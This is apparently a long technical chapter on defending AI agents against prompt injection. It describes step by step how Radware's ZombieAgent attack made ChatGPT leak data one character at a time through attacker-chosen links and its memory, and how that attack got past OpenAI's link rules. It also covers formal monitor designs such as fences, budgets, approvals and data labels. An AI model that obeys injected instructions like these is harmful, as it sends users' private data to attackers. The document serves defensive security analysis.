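Two attacks on ChatGPT by the security company Radware show how an implicit channel can remain open after a developer closes the explicit one. The first, ShadowLeak, targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent for long research tasks. According to the press article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, Radware injected instructions for the agent to add an employee's name and address to a link that Radware controlled, and then open the link. The website's log recorded both details. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an injected email designed to obtain the same details, which worked 50% of the time in testing.

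OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open links only exactly as it received them. ChatGPT refused to add anything to a link, even when instructed to.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the second attack got around this rule:

1. The attacker sends the user an email containing 37 complete addresses on the attacker's server, one for each letter, each digit and the space.
2. The user later asks ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, and ChatGPT reads the email.
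3. ChatGPT follows the email's instructions, finds the sensitive information and converts it to lower case.
4. ChatGPT opens the address for the first character, then the address for the second, and so on.
5. The attacker reads the text from the server's log.

ChatGPT never altered an address, so it followed OpenAI's rule throughout. Each visit selected one of 37 addresses and could therefore carry about 5.2 bits (log₂ 37). Twenty visits could carry about 104 bits, enough to spell out a short name and a telephone number.

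That figure assumes the attacker knows the order of the visits. If the requests arrive out of order, the attacker learns only how many times ChatGPT opened each address, and the limit for 20 visits falls to about 49 bits. Radware solved this by supplying a separate set of addresses for each position in the text, so that each address identifies both a character and its place. A 20-character text of letters and digits requires 720 addresses.

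The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so nothing on the user's computer could block them. In one version of the attack, ChatGPT sent the attacker email addresses from the user's inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious email to each address.

Radware also made the attack persist through ChatGPT's memory, which keeps notes between conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this with two rules. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat after reading from a connected service such as Gmail, and it could not open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. Radware's injection, in a file that the user shared, stored an instruction to read the attacker's email before answering any message. ChatGPT then used its memory before Gmail, which OpenAI allowed, and took the web addresses from the email.

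Radware reported the vulnerability on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. After the fix, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a public index or the user had supplied it.

### OpenAI's rule for links

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes the general rule that an agent may open an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already seen that exact address. The crawler has no access to conversations or accounts, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a particular user's data. If the crawler has not seen the address, the agent must try another website, or the user must approve the visit after seeing a warning.

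OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites but found two problems. Many trusted sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, as Anthropic's did in the Claude attack. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url. By March 2026, it covered page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links*, some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT requires the user's approval for every link to those sites.

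This rule is much stronger than the ban on altering addresses, because an attacker can no longer make up 37 addresses and email them to the user. But the attacker can still use addresses already in the index. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that a larger website or blog probably has 36 indexed pages, which its owner could assign one to each letter and digit, and adds that OpenAI's own technical paper acknowledges this. An attacker without such a site could presumably publish the pages and wait for the crawler to find them.

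The attacker could also use many more pages. With 1,024 indexed pages, each visit carries up to 10 bits, nearly twice as much as with 37. But the model would have to follow a much longer code, and an injection explaining it would be more conspicuous.

Asking the user for confirmation does little to close this channel. ChatGPT opens indexed pages without a warning, and even if it showed one, the user would see nothing private in the address. OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents leaks through the address itself, which doesn't rule out a leak through the choice of address.

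Embrace The Red suggests stopping an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, or storing each page for a few minutes so that a second visit sends no new request. Either would disrupt a code that uses one page per letter, since most words repeat letters, but would only slightly reduce how much information an attacker can receive. An attacker who sees the order in which an agent visits 20 different pages, chosen from 37, can still receive about 95 bits. Radware's method already uses a different address for each position, so it never repeats one, although all of those addresses would now have to be in the index.

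The rule also works only in products that apply it. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's earlier link check was missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS.

### What the attacker must observe

An implicit channel works only if the attacker can see the difference between the outcomes. Dongol demonstrates this with four small agents, each of which can reveal one bit about a secret:

| Case | What the injection causes | What the attacker must see |
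|---|---|---|
| Allow-List | The agent requests an approved page if the secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise | Whether a request went out |
| Tagged Branch | A model's answer makes the plan send either 1 or 0 | The message |
| Permission Probe | The agent calls an internal tool that a private setting allows or forbids | Which tool the monitor refused |
| Conditional Fetch | The agent reads one of the attacker's two pages, depending on the secret | Which page the agent read |

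**Allow-List.** The monitor lets the agent fetch only one newsletter's page. This stops an injection that tries to attach the secret to the attacker's web address, and an injected request for the newsletter reveals nothing by itself. But an injection can make the agent request either the newsletter or a forbidden page, depending on the secret. The monitor correctly allows the first request and denies the second, so an attacker with some view of the newsletter's traffic can learn the secret from whether a request went out.

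A formal analysis can miss this leak. In one of Dongol's attacker models, the attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but the analysis compares two runs only if the same number of calls reach the attacker between one untrusted read and the next. Suppose the agent always sends a completion message at the end. The attacker then receives two requests when the secret has one value and one request when it has the other. A real recipient would notice the difference, but the analysis reports no leak because it never compares the two runs. Dongol's step-by-step attacker model, which also records when each call occurs, detects the leak.

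**Tagged Branch.** This agent splits its work between two models. One runs a fixed plan and never sees untrusted content. The other reads that content and answers questions about it but has no tools. The surrounding program tags each piece of data as private or public, as in CaMeL, which also keeps untrusted content away from the model that plans tool calls. The monitor blocks any message to an outsider that contains private data.

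The plan asks the second model a question about the user's private notes and the attacker's email, then sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so the monitor allows either message. The injection makes the answer depend on the notes, so the attacker learns something about them by reading the message. This case requires the least access of the four, because the attacker only has to receive a message addressed to them.

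The tags follow data from one value to the next, but not the decision about which message to send. Dongol models CaMeL's normal mode, which has this gap. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values with the conditions that control them. In Tagged Branch, both messages would then count as private because the choice between them depended on private notes, and the monitor should refuse both. However, it would also refuse the message when there was no injection. Dongol did not model strict mode, so this effect is expected from the design but not proven. Neither mode's tags hide how long a branch takes to run.

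**Permission Probe.** A refusal can reveal private information. Suppose a user's private setting determines whether an agent may call a certain internal tool, and a prompt injection makes the agent try to call it. Outsiders cannot see the tool, so the attacker learns nothing from the call itself. But if the attacker can read an error message or log that names the refused tool, the attacker learns the setting.

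In Permission Probe, a refusal that names the tool tells the attacker enough, even if it leaves out the arguments. Naming the tool is harmless in another of Dongol's cases, where the monitor refuses a reply that contains private notes and the attacker learns about them only if the refusal includes the reply's text. A designer therefore has to work out what each refusal depends on before deciding how much of it others may see.

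**Conditional Fetch.** The injection makes the agent read one of two pages on the attacker's server. This works like ZombieAgent, but with two addresses instead of 37. Dongol treats reading a page as different from calling a tool, so a monitor that withdraws only the tools for sending data would not stop this attack. The attacker can see which page the agent reads because they run the server. The agent would be secure if they could not see this. To close the channel, the monitor must also block the agent from reading the attacker's pages once it has read untrusted content.

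### What a tool server can infer from ordinary calls

Agents also reveal information without any prompt injection. A company that provides a tool sees every request to it, and may draw conclusions about the user while providing the service correctly. Security researchers call such a party *honest-but-curious* or *semi-honest*. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a server that supplies tools through MCP could infer a user's request. In one example, an agent looks up normal blood pressure values and then requests low-sodium recipes, and the server infers that the user has high blood pressure.

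The server never sees the user's request. It sees the tools' descriptions, the arguments of each call and the results it returns. IntentMiner gives these to a language model, which analyses each call in three steps:

1. It infers the purpose of the call from the tool's name and description.
2. It adds details from the arguments, such as places and names.
3. It uses the result to confirm or correct the inference.

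The model then combines its conclusions about the separate calls into one statement of what the user wanted.

Yao and colleagues tested this on ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 simulated dialogues, of which 1,043 involve tool calls. Six models each served as the analyst, and three other models judged whether each inferred intent matched the original request. The average share of matches ranged from 73% with Qwen3 to 86% with Gemini 2.5, the only one of the six to reach the paper's headline figure of over 85%.

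These numbers reflect more than an implicit channel, because the server also receives the content of each call. In another example, the agent passes the user's high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes as arguments to a diet tool, so the server has little left to infer.

An experiment that removed one step at a time gives some idea of how much the other information reveals. Leaving out any of the three steps reduced the share of matches by 14% to 22%. When a user asked which languages people commonly speak in Brazil, the version without arguments missed the country's name but recovered most of the meaning, inferring that the user wanted to know about the languages of some country and whether Portuguese was one of them. That version still had access to the result, so the experiment does not show what a server could learn from the choice of tool alone.

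There are other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. In the formal description of the attack, one server receives every call, but a real agent may split its calls among several companies. The judges were language models. The dialogues also contain few sensitive requests. Only 204 of the 11,300 include the word "health", and some of those are about the environment.

Yao and colleagues propose three defences, which they did not test. Homomorphic encryption would let a server compute on encrypted arguments and return an encrypted result. This would hide the content of a call but not which tool the agent had used. A trusted intermediary could forward calls without revealing who made them, so the server could not link an inference to a person. The agent could also send decoy requests. For example, it might follow a question about HIV medication with a request for a popular-science article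 on HIV, so that the user appears to be a medical professional. Decoys require extra calls, and the operator of a server that handles many sessions may learn to recognise them.

### When a few bits matter

A channel that carries five bits per visit works well for stealing a short secret but not a document. The table shows the minimum number of visits needed to convey each secret in full, assuming every visit succeeds and the attacker sees the visits in order.

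| Secret | Size in bits | Visits with 2 pages | Visits with 37 pages | Visits with 1,024 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A six-digit login code | 19.9 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| A random 128-bit key | 128 | 128 | 25 | 13 |
| A page of 3,000 characters from ZombieAgent's alphabet | 15,628 | 15,629 | 3,000 | 1,563 |

The last row overstates the size of real text, because ordinary language is partly predictable and can be compressed. Even with compression, the agent would have to make hundreds of visits, which a monitor could easily notice or limit. By comparison, a single ShadowLeak request could carry a complete name and address. Closing the explicit channel therefore protects long documents reasonably well, even while the implicit one stays open.

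Mistakes also make long secrets harder to steal. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* reports a 93.8% success rate for the choice channel. If each visit had that chance of success and errors were independent, four visits would all be correct about 77% of the time, but 20 visits would all be correct only about 28% of the time. The attacker could repeat characters to correct errors, but this would take more visits.

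The lowest numbers in the table also require the agent to encode the secret efficiently. A six-digit code fits into four visits only if the agent converts it to base 37. An injection that assigns one page to each digit is simpler and takes six visits, which the agent can still complete before many login codes expire.

An agent can reveal a yes-or-no secret through any two outcomes that an attacker can tell apart, such as visiting a page and not visiting it. Such a secret may be worth more to the attacker than pages of ordinary correspondence if it is whether a company plans to buy a competitor, a patient has tested positive or a house will be empty next week. Limiting the number of visits cannot protect the secret unless the limit is zero. The designer has to make sure that nothing the attacker can observe depends on the secret, for example by keeping it out of the agent's context while the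 agent visits outside pages.

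## Combinations of tools that are harmless separately

An agent that can read private mail is fairly safe if it cannot send anything out, and an agent that can fetch web pages is fairly safe if it holds nothing private. If one agent can do both, an attacker may be able to use the web tool to collect the mail the agent has read. A designer who approves tools one at a time will miss leaks of this kind.

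### A leak that needs two tools

The email summariser that leaked Alice's account number is the simplest case. Dongol calls it Leaky Summariser. Its plan has three steps: read the account number from a trusted source, read an email from the inbox, and write a summary. The monitor keeps a list of the tools the agent may use, which here contains the inbox and the fetch tool. Taking either one off the list stops the attack:

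- *With only the inbox*, the attacker's email enters the context and the model may try to fetch the attacker's page. The monitor denies the fetch, so nothing reaches the attacker. Alice still gets her summary.
- *With only the fetch tool*, the monitor denies the agent's request to read the inbox. The attacker's instruction never enters the context, so the model has nothing to obey. Alice gets no summary of her email either.

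The agent is relatively secure with either tool alone but leaks when it has both. Dongol concludes that relative security is not *compositional*, meaning that an analyst cannot determine whether a set of tools is relatively secure by checking its parts separately.

The fetch tool is harmless by itself only if the assistant follows the fixed plan. That plan never fetches anything, so with the inbox closed no outside text can reach the model. The example assistant, however, chooses its own calls, and it might fetch an attacker's page while answering an ordinary question. The page could contain instructions that make the next fetch send the account number to the attacker. The fetch tool alone can therefore leak private information once it is in this assistant's context.

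Dongol proves a composition theorem that lets an analyst check the agent and the monitor separately and then combine the results, so one proof about a monitor applies to every plan. The analyst cannot use the theorem to approve the inbox and the fetch tool separately.

### Why removing a tool can worsen the verdict

Under relative security, taking a tool away can make an agent less safe, and Dongol describes a case. Suppose the plan sends the attacker a secret by design, using a tool called Send. An injection makes the agent fetch a web address that contains the same secret. The table shows what each agent discloses as the designer changes the tools.

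| Tools allowed | Reference agent | Real agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send and Fetch | Discloses the secret | Discloses the secret | Secure |
| Fetch only | Discloses nothing | Discloses the secret | Leak |
| Send only | Discloses the secret | Discloses the secret | Secure |
| Neither | Discloses nothing | Discloses nothing | Secure |

With both tools, the plan already gives the attacker everything that the injected fetch would. Once the designer revokes Send, the reference agent can no longer disclose the secret, but the real agent can still leak it through the injected fetch.

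Two disclosures can count as equal under relative security even if they use different tools, as another of Dongol's agents, Status Page, shows. When it receives an empty email, its plan is to post a secret report on a public page, but an injection makes it send the same report in a message instead. The injected message satisfies relative security, which compares the reports the attacker can tell apart, regardless of which tool reveals them.

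The attacker learns the same secret before and after Send is revoked, but the standard for judging the agent secure changes. That can be useful, because a designer who revokes Send to keep the secret private would want to know that Fetch still discloses it. But the changing standard makes relative security a poor measure for comparing two sets of tools. A fixed disclosure bound is better for that purpose because revoking Send doesn't change the result. With or without Send, the agent meets a bound that allows the secret to be disclosed and fails one that allows no disclosure.

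In practice, a designer has to repeat the analysis after removing a tool as well as after adding one.

### What happened when protocols shared keys

Cryptographers met a similar problem in the 1990s, when the same users began to run many protocols at once. The best-known result is in *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998), which describes an attacker who writes a new protocol that uses the same keys as a target protocol. The new protocol is "individually very strong", but it interacts with the target in a way that harms security. An attacker can construct such a protocol for any target, provided that the two share some secret information.

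In this attack the attacker has to persuade people to adopt the new protocol, and it was unclear at first how often ordinary protocols interfered with each other by accident. Kelsey wrote at the time, in a message quoted in a mailing-list reply by Keromytis (1997), that he had struggled to find an existing example, although people at the workshop gave him several. *Feasibility of multi-protocol attacks* (2006) later found that such accidents were common. Of the 30 protocols it examined from the literature, 23 were vulnerable when they ran alongside others with which they shared keys.

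Users had good reasons to share keys. *Mixed Strand Spaces*, by Thayer Fábrega, Herzog and Guttman, mentions the cost of certifying each key, software libraries that encourage reuse, and smart cards with little storage. One of its examples is the Neuman-Stubblebine protocol, which has two parts. In the first, a key server gives a client and another server a shared session key, along with a ticket that the client can reuse. In the second, the client presents the ticket to reconnect without involving the key server.

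Participants in the second part produce random numbers encrypted with the session key. In the first part, the server accepts a message of that form as proof that the client is present. An attacker can therefore obtain the proof from a session of the second part, and the server then completes the first part without a client. Thayer Fábrega and colleagues repaired the second part by putting two items in each encrypted message instead of one.

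Guttman and Thayer Fábrega (2000), in *Protocol Independence through Disjoint Encryption*, turned this repair into a general condition. They call the protocol under study *primary* and everything else that runs beside it *secondary*. As Guttman sets it out in his lectures, the condition has two halves:

- The secondary protocols never create an encrypted message that the primary protocol would accept as its own.
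- The secondary protocols never take a private value out of one of the primary protocol's encrypted messages and send it on in a new form.

If both hold, the primary protocol still achieves in the mixture every secrecy or authentication goal that it achieves alone. The secondary protocols may still read public-key certificates and pass on tickets from the primary one, since neither exposes a private value. Designers can satisfy the condition by putting a different protocol number inside every encrypted message or by using separate keys for each protocol, though separate keys may be expensive.

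In their proof, Guttman and Thayer Fábrega take any run in which an attack on the primary protocol succeeds and find every route by which something sent in a secondary protocol reaches the primary one. Under the condition, they can remove all these routes and still have a valid run containing the attack. The attack therefore works without the secondary protocols, so it can't exist if the primary protocol is secure alone. The guarantee covers only attacks on the primary protocol, not harm to the secondary ones.

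An agent's shared context corresponds to the shared keys. Text that one tool brings in can influence every later call, and data that one tool reads can leave through any other. An agent meets neither half of the condition unless its designer separates the tools. Labels such as protocol numbers are of limited help, because a model may ignore them. Giving each group of tools its own model and context is closer to using separate keys.

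Many protocols contain what Guttman (2009) calls "blank slots", which other protocols fill with their own messages. Agents share this complication, because a model can put anything from its context into the address of a web page or the description of a calendar event.

### How fast the combinations multiply

A designer might try to test every combination of tools. The table shows how many combinations there are, ignoring the order in which the agent uses the tools.

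| Tools | Pairs | Triples | All sets of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples of tools to test, and adding one more tool creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples. Each triple can be used in six orders, and the order can matter because an injected instruction has to reach the model before the model can follow it. Each test would also need many different injected texts, since a model that resists one may follow another.

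Analysts don't need to test most combinations of tools, because tools interact through the data they move. They can work out which combinations are harmful without running them if they know what data each tool brings into the agent's context and what data it sends out.

### Tracing paths from private data to a sink

The analyst draws a graph from the service inventory:

1. Draw a point for each place where data can be, such as the mailbox, the agent's context, and each outside person or server.
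2. For each tool, draw an arrow in every direction in which it moves data. Reading mail moves data from the mailbox to the context. Fetching a page moves the address from the context to the site's operator and the page from the site to the context.
3. Mark the places that hold private data, the places where an attacker can write, and the places an attacker can observe.
4. Look for a path from somewhere the attacker can write to the context. This path delivers the injection.
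5. Look for a path from private data through the context to somewhere the attacker can observe. This path delivers the data.

If both paths exist, the analyst assumes that an attacker can use them. A computer can search such a graph by following each arrow once. For an agent with 20 tools, that may mean following about 40 arrows instead of checking more than a million sets of tools.

The next table applies this to the example assistant's six pairs of tools. It assumes that creating a calendar event returns no details of existing events, and it leaves out anything private in the user's own request.

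| Pair of tools | Private data from | Attacker's text from | Sink | Leak possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail, search files | Mail, files | Mail, shared files | None | No |
| Read mail, create event | Mail | Mail | Invitation | Yes |
| Read mail, fetch page | Mail | Mail, web pages | Page request | Yes |
| Search files, create event | Files | Shared files | Invitation | Yes |
| Search files, fetch page | Files | Shared files, web pages | Page request | Yes |
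| Create event, fetch page | None | Web pages | Invitation, page request | No |

Four of the six pairs of tools can leak private data because each contains one tool that reads it and one that reaches outsiders. Every set of three tools includes at least one of these pairs, as does the full set of four, so 9 of the 11 combinations of two or more tools can leak.

The graph also shows which fixes are incomplete. If a designer removes only the fetch tool, the agent can still send the mail to an outsider in a calendar invitation. To close every path by removing tools, the designer would have to remove both tools that read private data or both tools that reach outsiders. A narrower rule, such as a limit on who may receive an invitation, can break a path at a single arrow.

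A small change in one service can invalidate an analysis of which tools are safe together. For example, a calendar service might respond to a clash by returning the title of the existing event. That title may be private. It may also come from an attacker's earlier invitation and contain instructions, and the assistant can then invite the attacker to a new event. The ability to create events is then enough for the whole attack. Dongol also points out that a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source, even though it belongs to the user.

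Unlike relative security, this analysis gives results that always change in the expected direction when tools are added or removed. A new tool can add arrows but cannot remove a path, and removing a tool cannot create one. If the full set of tools has no dangerous path, no smaller set has one either. The drawback is that intended disclosures also count as paths. For example, an assistant that tells a stranger whether the user is free on Tuesday has a path from the calendar to that stranger, and the analyst has to decide whether the task calls for it.

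Missing arrows are a greater danger than false alarms. The analyst needs an arrow to every other agent that this one can ask for help, as in the ServiceNow attack. Refusals that outsiders can see also need arrows, as do notes that one session saves and another reads. Implicit channels usually need no arrow of their own. If an agent reveals a secret by choosing which of two web pages to request, the arrow for page requests already covers the leak.

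### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reduced this analysis to three questions in June 2025. He named the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside

If an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally, an attacker may be able to make it send the private data out. Willison directed his warning about this risk mainly at users who connect tools from different suppliers to one assistant, because no single supplier can see the whole combination.

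The trifecta doesn't track how data flows between tools. This loses little for an agent with one context, since every source feeds that context and every sink draws from it. The analyst asks whether each tool provides private data, untrusted content or a sink, which takes 60 answers for an agent with 20 tools, and then checks whether the tools together provide all three. One tool can provide more than one of these. For example, reading mail provides both private data and untrusted content, so adding any sink completes the trifecta. The test can be too strict for an agent that keeps some tools in separate contexts, because the private data may have no route to the sink.

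Requesting even an approved page, such as the newsletter in Dongol's Allow-List example, counts as communication with the outside if the attacker can see the requests.

A more serious objection is that the trifecta covers only data theft. TrendAI's support-ticket agent encrypted every customer's email address with an attacker's passphrase and sent nothing to anyone. The agent had access to private data and untrusted content, but the attack needed no outside communication, so checking for the trifecta would not have flagged it.

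### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published a broader version in October 2025, which it called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three and cannot start again with a fresh context, Meta says the agent should not work without supervision. A person has to approve its actions, or another reliable check has to validate them.

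The rule now includes changing state as well as communication, so it covers the case of the encrypted email addresses. It also covers the example assistant, which has all three properties in nearly every useful task, so the user would have to approve the assistant's actions or split its work into sessions with fewer tools.

Willison welcomed the inclusion of state changes but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked untrustworthy input combined with state changes as safe. The last pair in the table above illustrates his concern. An assistant that can only fetch pages and create calendar events reads no private data, but a malicious page could make it send insulting invitations from the user's account. A defender of the rule can answer that the calendar is a sensitive system, because misusing it harms the user, so this assistant already has all three properties. That answer is reasonable,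 but it would make almost any account worth connecting to an agent a sensitive system, and many agents that seem to have two properties would then have three.

Checking each session separately can also miss an attack that spans two. Suppose a session with untrustworthy input and the power to change state saves a note. A later session with access to private mail and the ability to send messages reads it. Each session appears to have only two properties, but an instruction hidden in the note can make the second session leak the mail. ZombieAgent similarly used ChatGPT's memory to carry an instruction from one conversation into others.

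The best response is to treat everything written by a session that handled untrustworthy input as untrustworthy too. The second session then has all three properties and requires supervision. The system has to record where each note came from and keep that record when an agent copies or summarises the note. Without such records, a designer can still draw the saved note on the graph, with one arrow from the first session to the note and another from the note to the second session.

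The rule addresses only prompt injection, so an agent that meets it can still be unsafe in other ways. In tests by Dong and colleagues, two models put customers' details into a tool call even though no attacker had written anything. Such an agent handles private data and communicates externally, a combination the rule allows.

### Experiments on tool chains

Path analysis shows which chains of calls are possible, but only experiments can show whether models carry them out. In *Servant, Stalker, Predator*, Noever (2025) examined 95 agents that use MCP to reach several services, such as browser automation, financial analysis, location tracking and code deployment. Noever had them combine tasks that were each harmless and authorised, and classified the results with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The harmful chains included data theft, financial manipulation and damage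 to computer infrastructure.

Noever concludes that keeping services separate fails as a protection when one agent can coordinate actions across them. The attack chains support this, since each crosses a boundary that no single service could enforce. They are weaker evidence of how often such attacks occur, and Noever calls the experimental framework "barebones" and proposes three further experiments. Noever also writes that the attack surface grows exponentially with each added capability. The number of possible tool sets does grow exponentially, but the number of separate weaknesses need not, since all nine dangerous combinations in the example assistant come from the same four pairs.

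In *STAC* (short for "sequential tool attack chaining"), a September 2025 paper, Jing-Jing Li and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed. An automated system first composed a chain of tool calls that looked harmless until the last one and ran it in a simulated environment to confirm that it caused the intended harm. The system then wrote a conversation meant to lead an agent through those calls one by one. This produced 483 cases, with 1,352 sets of interactions between users, agents and environments.

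The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time in most settings, including against GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues also tried defending the agent with extra instructions. The best defence, asking the agent to reason about the effects of its actions, reduced the success rate by up to 28.8%, but many attacks still worked.

These rates do not apply directly to prompt injection. In *STAC* the attacker writes the user's side of the conversation, whereas a prompt injection attacker has to get the model to obey text in an email or on a web page. The models tested also date from 2025, and newer ones resist injections better. The result is more directly relevant to monitors, because one that judges each call alone would have had little reason to flag these chains before the last step, when the earlier calls had already set up the attack. To intervene sooner, it would need a record of what the agent had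 read and done.

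## Restricting tools and data flows after untrusted input

A monitor that records what an agent has read can use that record to limit what the agent does next. The simplest limit is to withdraw tools once the agent reads something a stranger could have written. Other restrictions leave the tools in place but control how often the agent calls them, which exact calls it makes or what data those calls carry. Each restriction removes some of the services in the agent's inventory, and most also make the agent less useful to the user.

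### Fences

A *fence* withdraws tools from the agent once it has read, or is about to read, untrusted content. In Dongol's Fenced Summariser example, the monitor revokes the fetch tool as the agent reads Alice's email. An injected fetch then fails as if the agent had never had the tool, and Alice still gets her summary.

Dongol's *fence theorem* extends this result to every fixed plan. It states that the agent is relatively secure, however readily its model obeys strangers, under these conditions:

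- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call.
- Nothing restores those tools later in the run.
- Each injected instruction that the model obeys produces a single tool call.
- The moments at which the model obeys do not depend on the user's secrets or the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages they receive, but not refused calls or exact timing.
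- The run ends. If the agent loops for ever, the model must not go on obeying injections without a break.

The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. The two behave identically until the first untrusted read, because the model has not yet read an injection. After that, they differ only in the injected calls, which the monitor denies without changing its own state. The reference agent waits while the real agent makes a call that has no effect, and then both take the same step of the plan. The attacker therefore receives the same messages from both.

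Three more of Dongol's agents show why the restriction cannot come later. In these agents, the plan uses a command called Lock to withdraw the Send tool itself.

| Agent | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in memory |
| Early Fence | Lock, then read the email | Nothing |

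Middle Fence can leak data even though the agent locks Send before it reads the secret. The agent's memory may hold data from an earlier session, and the model can send that data in the gap between receiving the email and locking Send. Fenced Summariser has no such gap because its monitor revokes the tool in the same step that admits the email.

Processor barriers against speculative execution inspired the fence, but they are easier to place. The instruction that leaks data is already in the program, so designers can put a barrier just before it. An injection, however, tells the model to make a new call that leaks data, and the model may make that call at any time after reading the injection.

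Fences are harder to maintain when an agent handles a series of requests, because it needs its removed tools back for later requests. In Dongol's Stale Loop, the monitor restores Send for each new report while the previous email is still in the context, so the model can follow instructions in the old email and send the new report. A *session fence* restores tools only when the model restarts with an empty context.

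Even restoring tools only in a new session fails if untrusted content from the old session survives. Dongol models SpAIware, a 2024 attack in which a document or web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, ChatGPT displayed an image whose address contained the user's messages, and loading the image sent them to the attacker. A session fence that treats this memory as trusted restores the image tool and then loads the attacker's instruction. The monitor therefore has to treat loading the memory as another untrusted read.

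An injection can also get past a fence without making a call. In Poisoned Variable, the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email back to its author. The injection overwrites the stored email with the secret, so the plan's own call sends the secret to the email's author. The fence cannot revoke Send because the plan needs it. Dongol's solution is to run whatever the injection starts on a copy of the agent's memory, discard the changes, and use a fence that covers reads as well as calls.

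How much a fence interferes with a task depends on what the agent must do after reading untrusted input. A fence would withdraw event creation and page fetching from the example assistant as soon as it read any mail. The assistant could then summarise messages but could not book a meeting that somebody had requested by email.

### Budgets and approvals

A *budget* allows a fixed number of calls to a tool. If the plan's budget is one message and the agent sends it before reading anything untrusted, the monitor denies every injected message. Dongol proves this for all injections that try to use Send.

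The result changes if the agent reads untrusted input before it sends anything. In Budget Race, the agent is allowed to send only one message and plans to answer a meeting request with Alice's calendar. The request contains an injection that makes the agent first send her private reset code to the attacker. The monitor allows this message because a budget limits the number of calls, not their contents. The message uses up the budget, so the monitor then blocks the calendar reply.

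An *approval* lets the agent use a tool that a fence would otherwise block after the agent has read untrusted content. It matters whether the user approves the tool or the exact call. Dongol compares the two kinds of approval using an agent that repeatedly reads an email, takes a reply that Alice has approved, and sends it.

In Tool Approval, Alice's approval applies to whatever message the agent sends next. An injection can take effect after she approves her reply but before the agent sends it. The agent then sends private data from its memory, and the monitor allows this because the approval has not been used. The injected message uses up the approval, so Alice's own reply never goes out.

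In Call Approval, the monitor permits only a message identical to the one Alice approved. It blocks an injected message with different contents, and the approval remains valid for her reply. Dongol proves that every approved reply eventually goes out and that nothing else does, provided the model does not obey injections forever.

An attacker who can measure timing may still learn something about private data. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent try to send a private code. If the code equals the approved reply, the monitor allows the injected call and the message leaves one step early. Otherwise the reply leaves at its usual time, so the attacker learns whether the code matches the reply. For a random six-digit code, a given reply matches one time in a million, so this leak is usually minor. It would matter more for a secret with only a few possible values.

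Dongol's model also treats Alice's approval as trustworthy. In practice, an agent may ask the user to approve a call that it drafted under the influence of an injection. The user therefore has to check the whole call, which for a calendar event includes the guests and description. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval prompts cause fatigue and expose users to social engineering.

### Labels on data

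A fence applies the same restriction to everything the agent does after a stranger's email arrives. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, allows finer distinctions by labeling data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every part is trusted, and a person may read it only if they may read every part.

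Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise a budget file and an email about it from Dan, the supplier, then send the summary to her colleague Bob. Carol also works on the budget.

| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| Budget file | Trusted | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| Dan's email | Untrusted | Alice, Bob, Dan |
| Summary | Untrusted | Alice, Bob |

The last row follows from the other three. With T for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for the operation that combines labels, the calculation is:

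(T, everyone) ⊔ (T, {Alice, Bob, Carol}) ⊔ (U, {Alice, Bob, Dan}) = (U, {Alice, Bob})

Before each call, FIDES can apply two rules:

1. A call with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if trusted data determined the choice of tool and its arguments.
2. A call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient may read that data.

The second rule allows the agent to send the summary to Bob but not to Dan, who isn't allowed to see the budget. The first rule, applied to an agent with a single context, blocks both messages if sending counts as consequential, because the model chose the call after reading Dan's email, so Alice would not get what she asked for.

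FIDES avoids this by hiding the email from the model that chooses the calls. It stores the email in a variable and shows that model only the variable's name. A second, *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the contents and writes the summary into another variable. The first model then issues a call to send that variable to Bob. It has chosen the tool and the recipient without seeing Dan's text, so both are trusted, and the designer can relax the first rule to allow an untrusted message body. Dan could still sabotage the summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to leave it blank, but he could not change who receives it.

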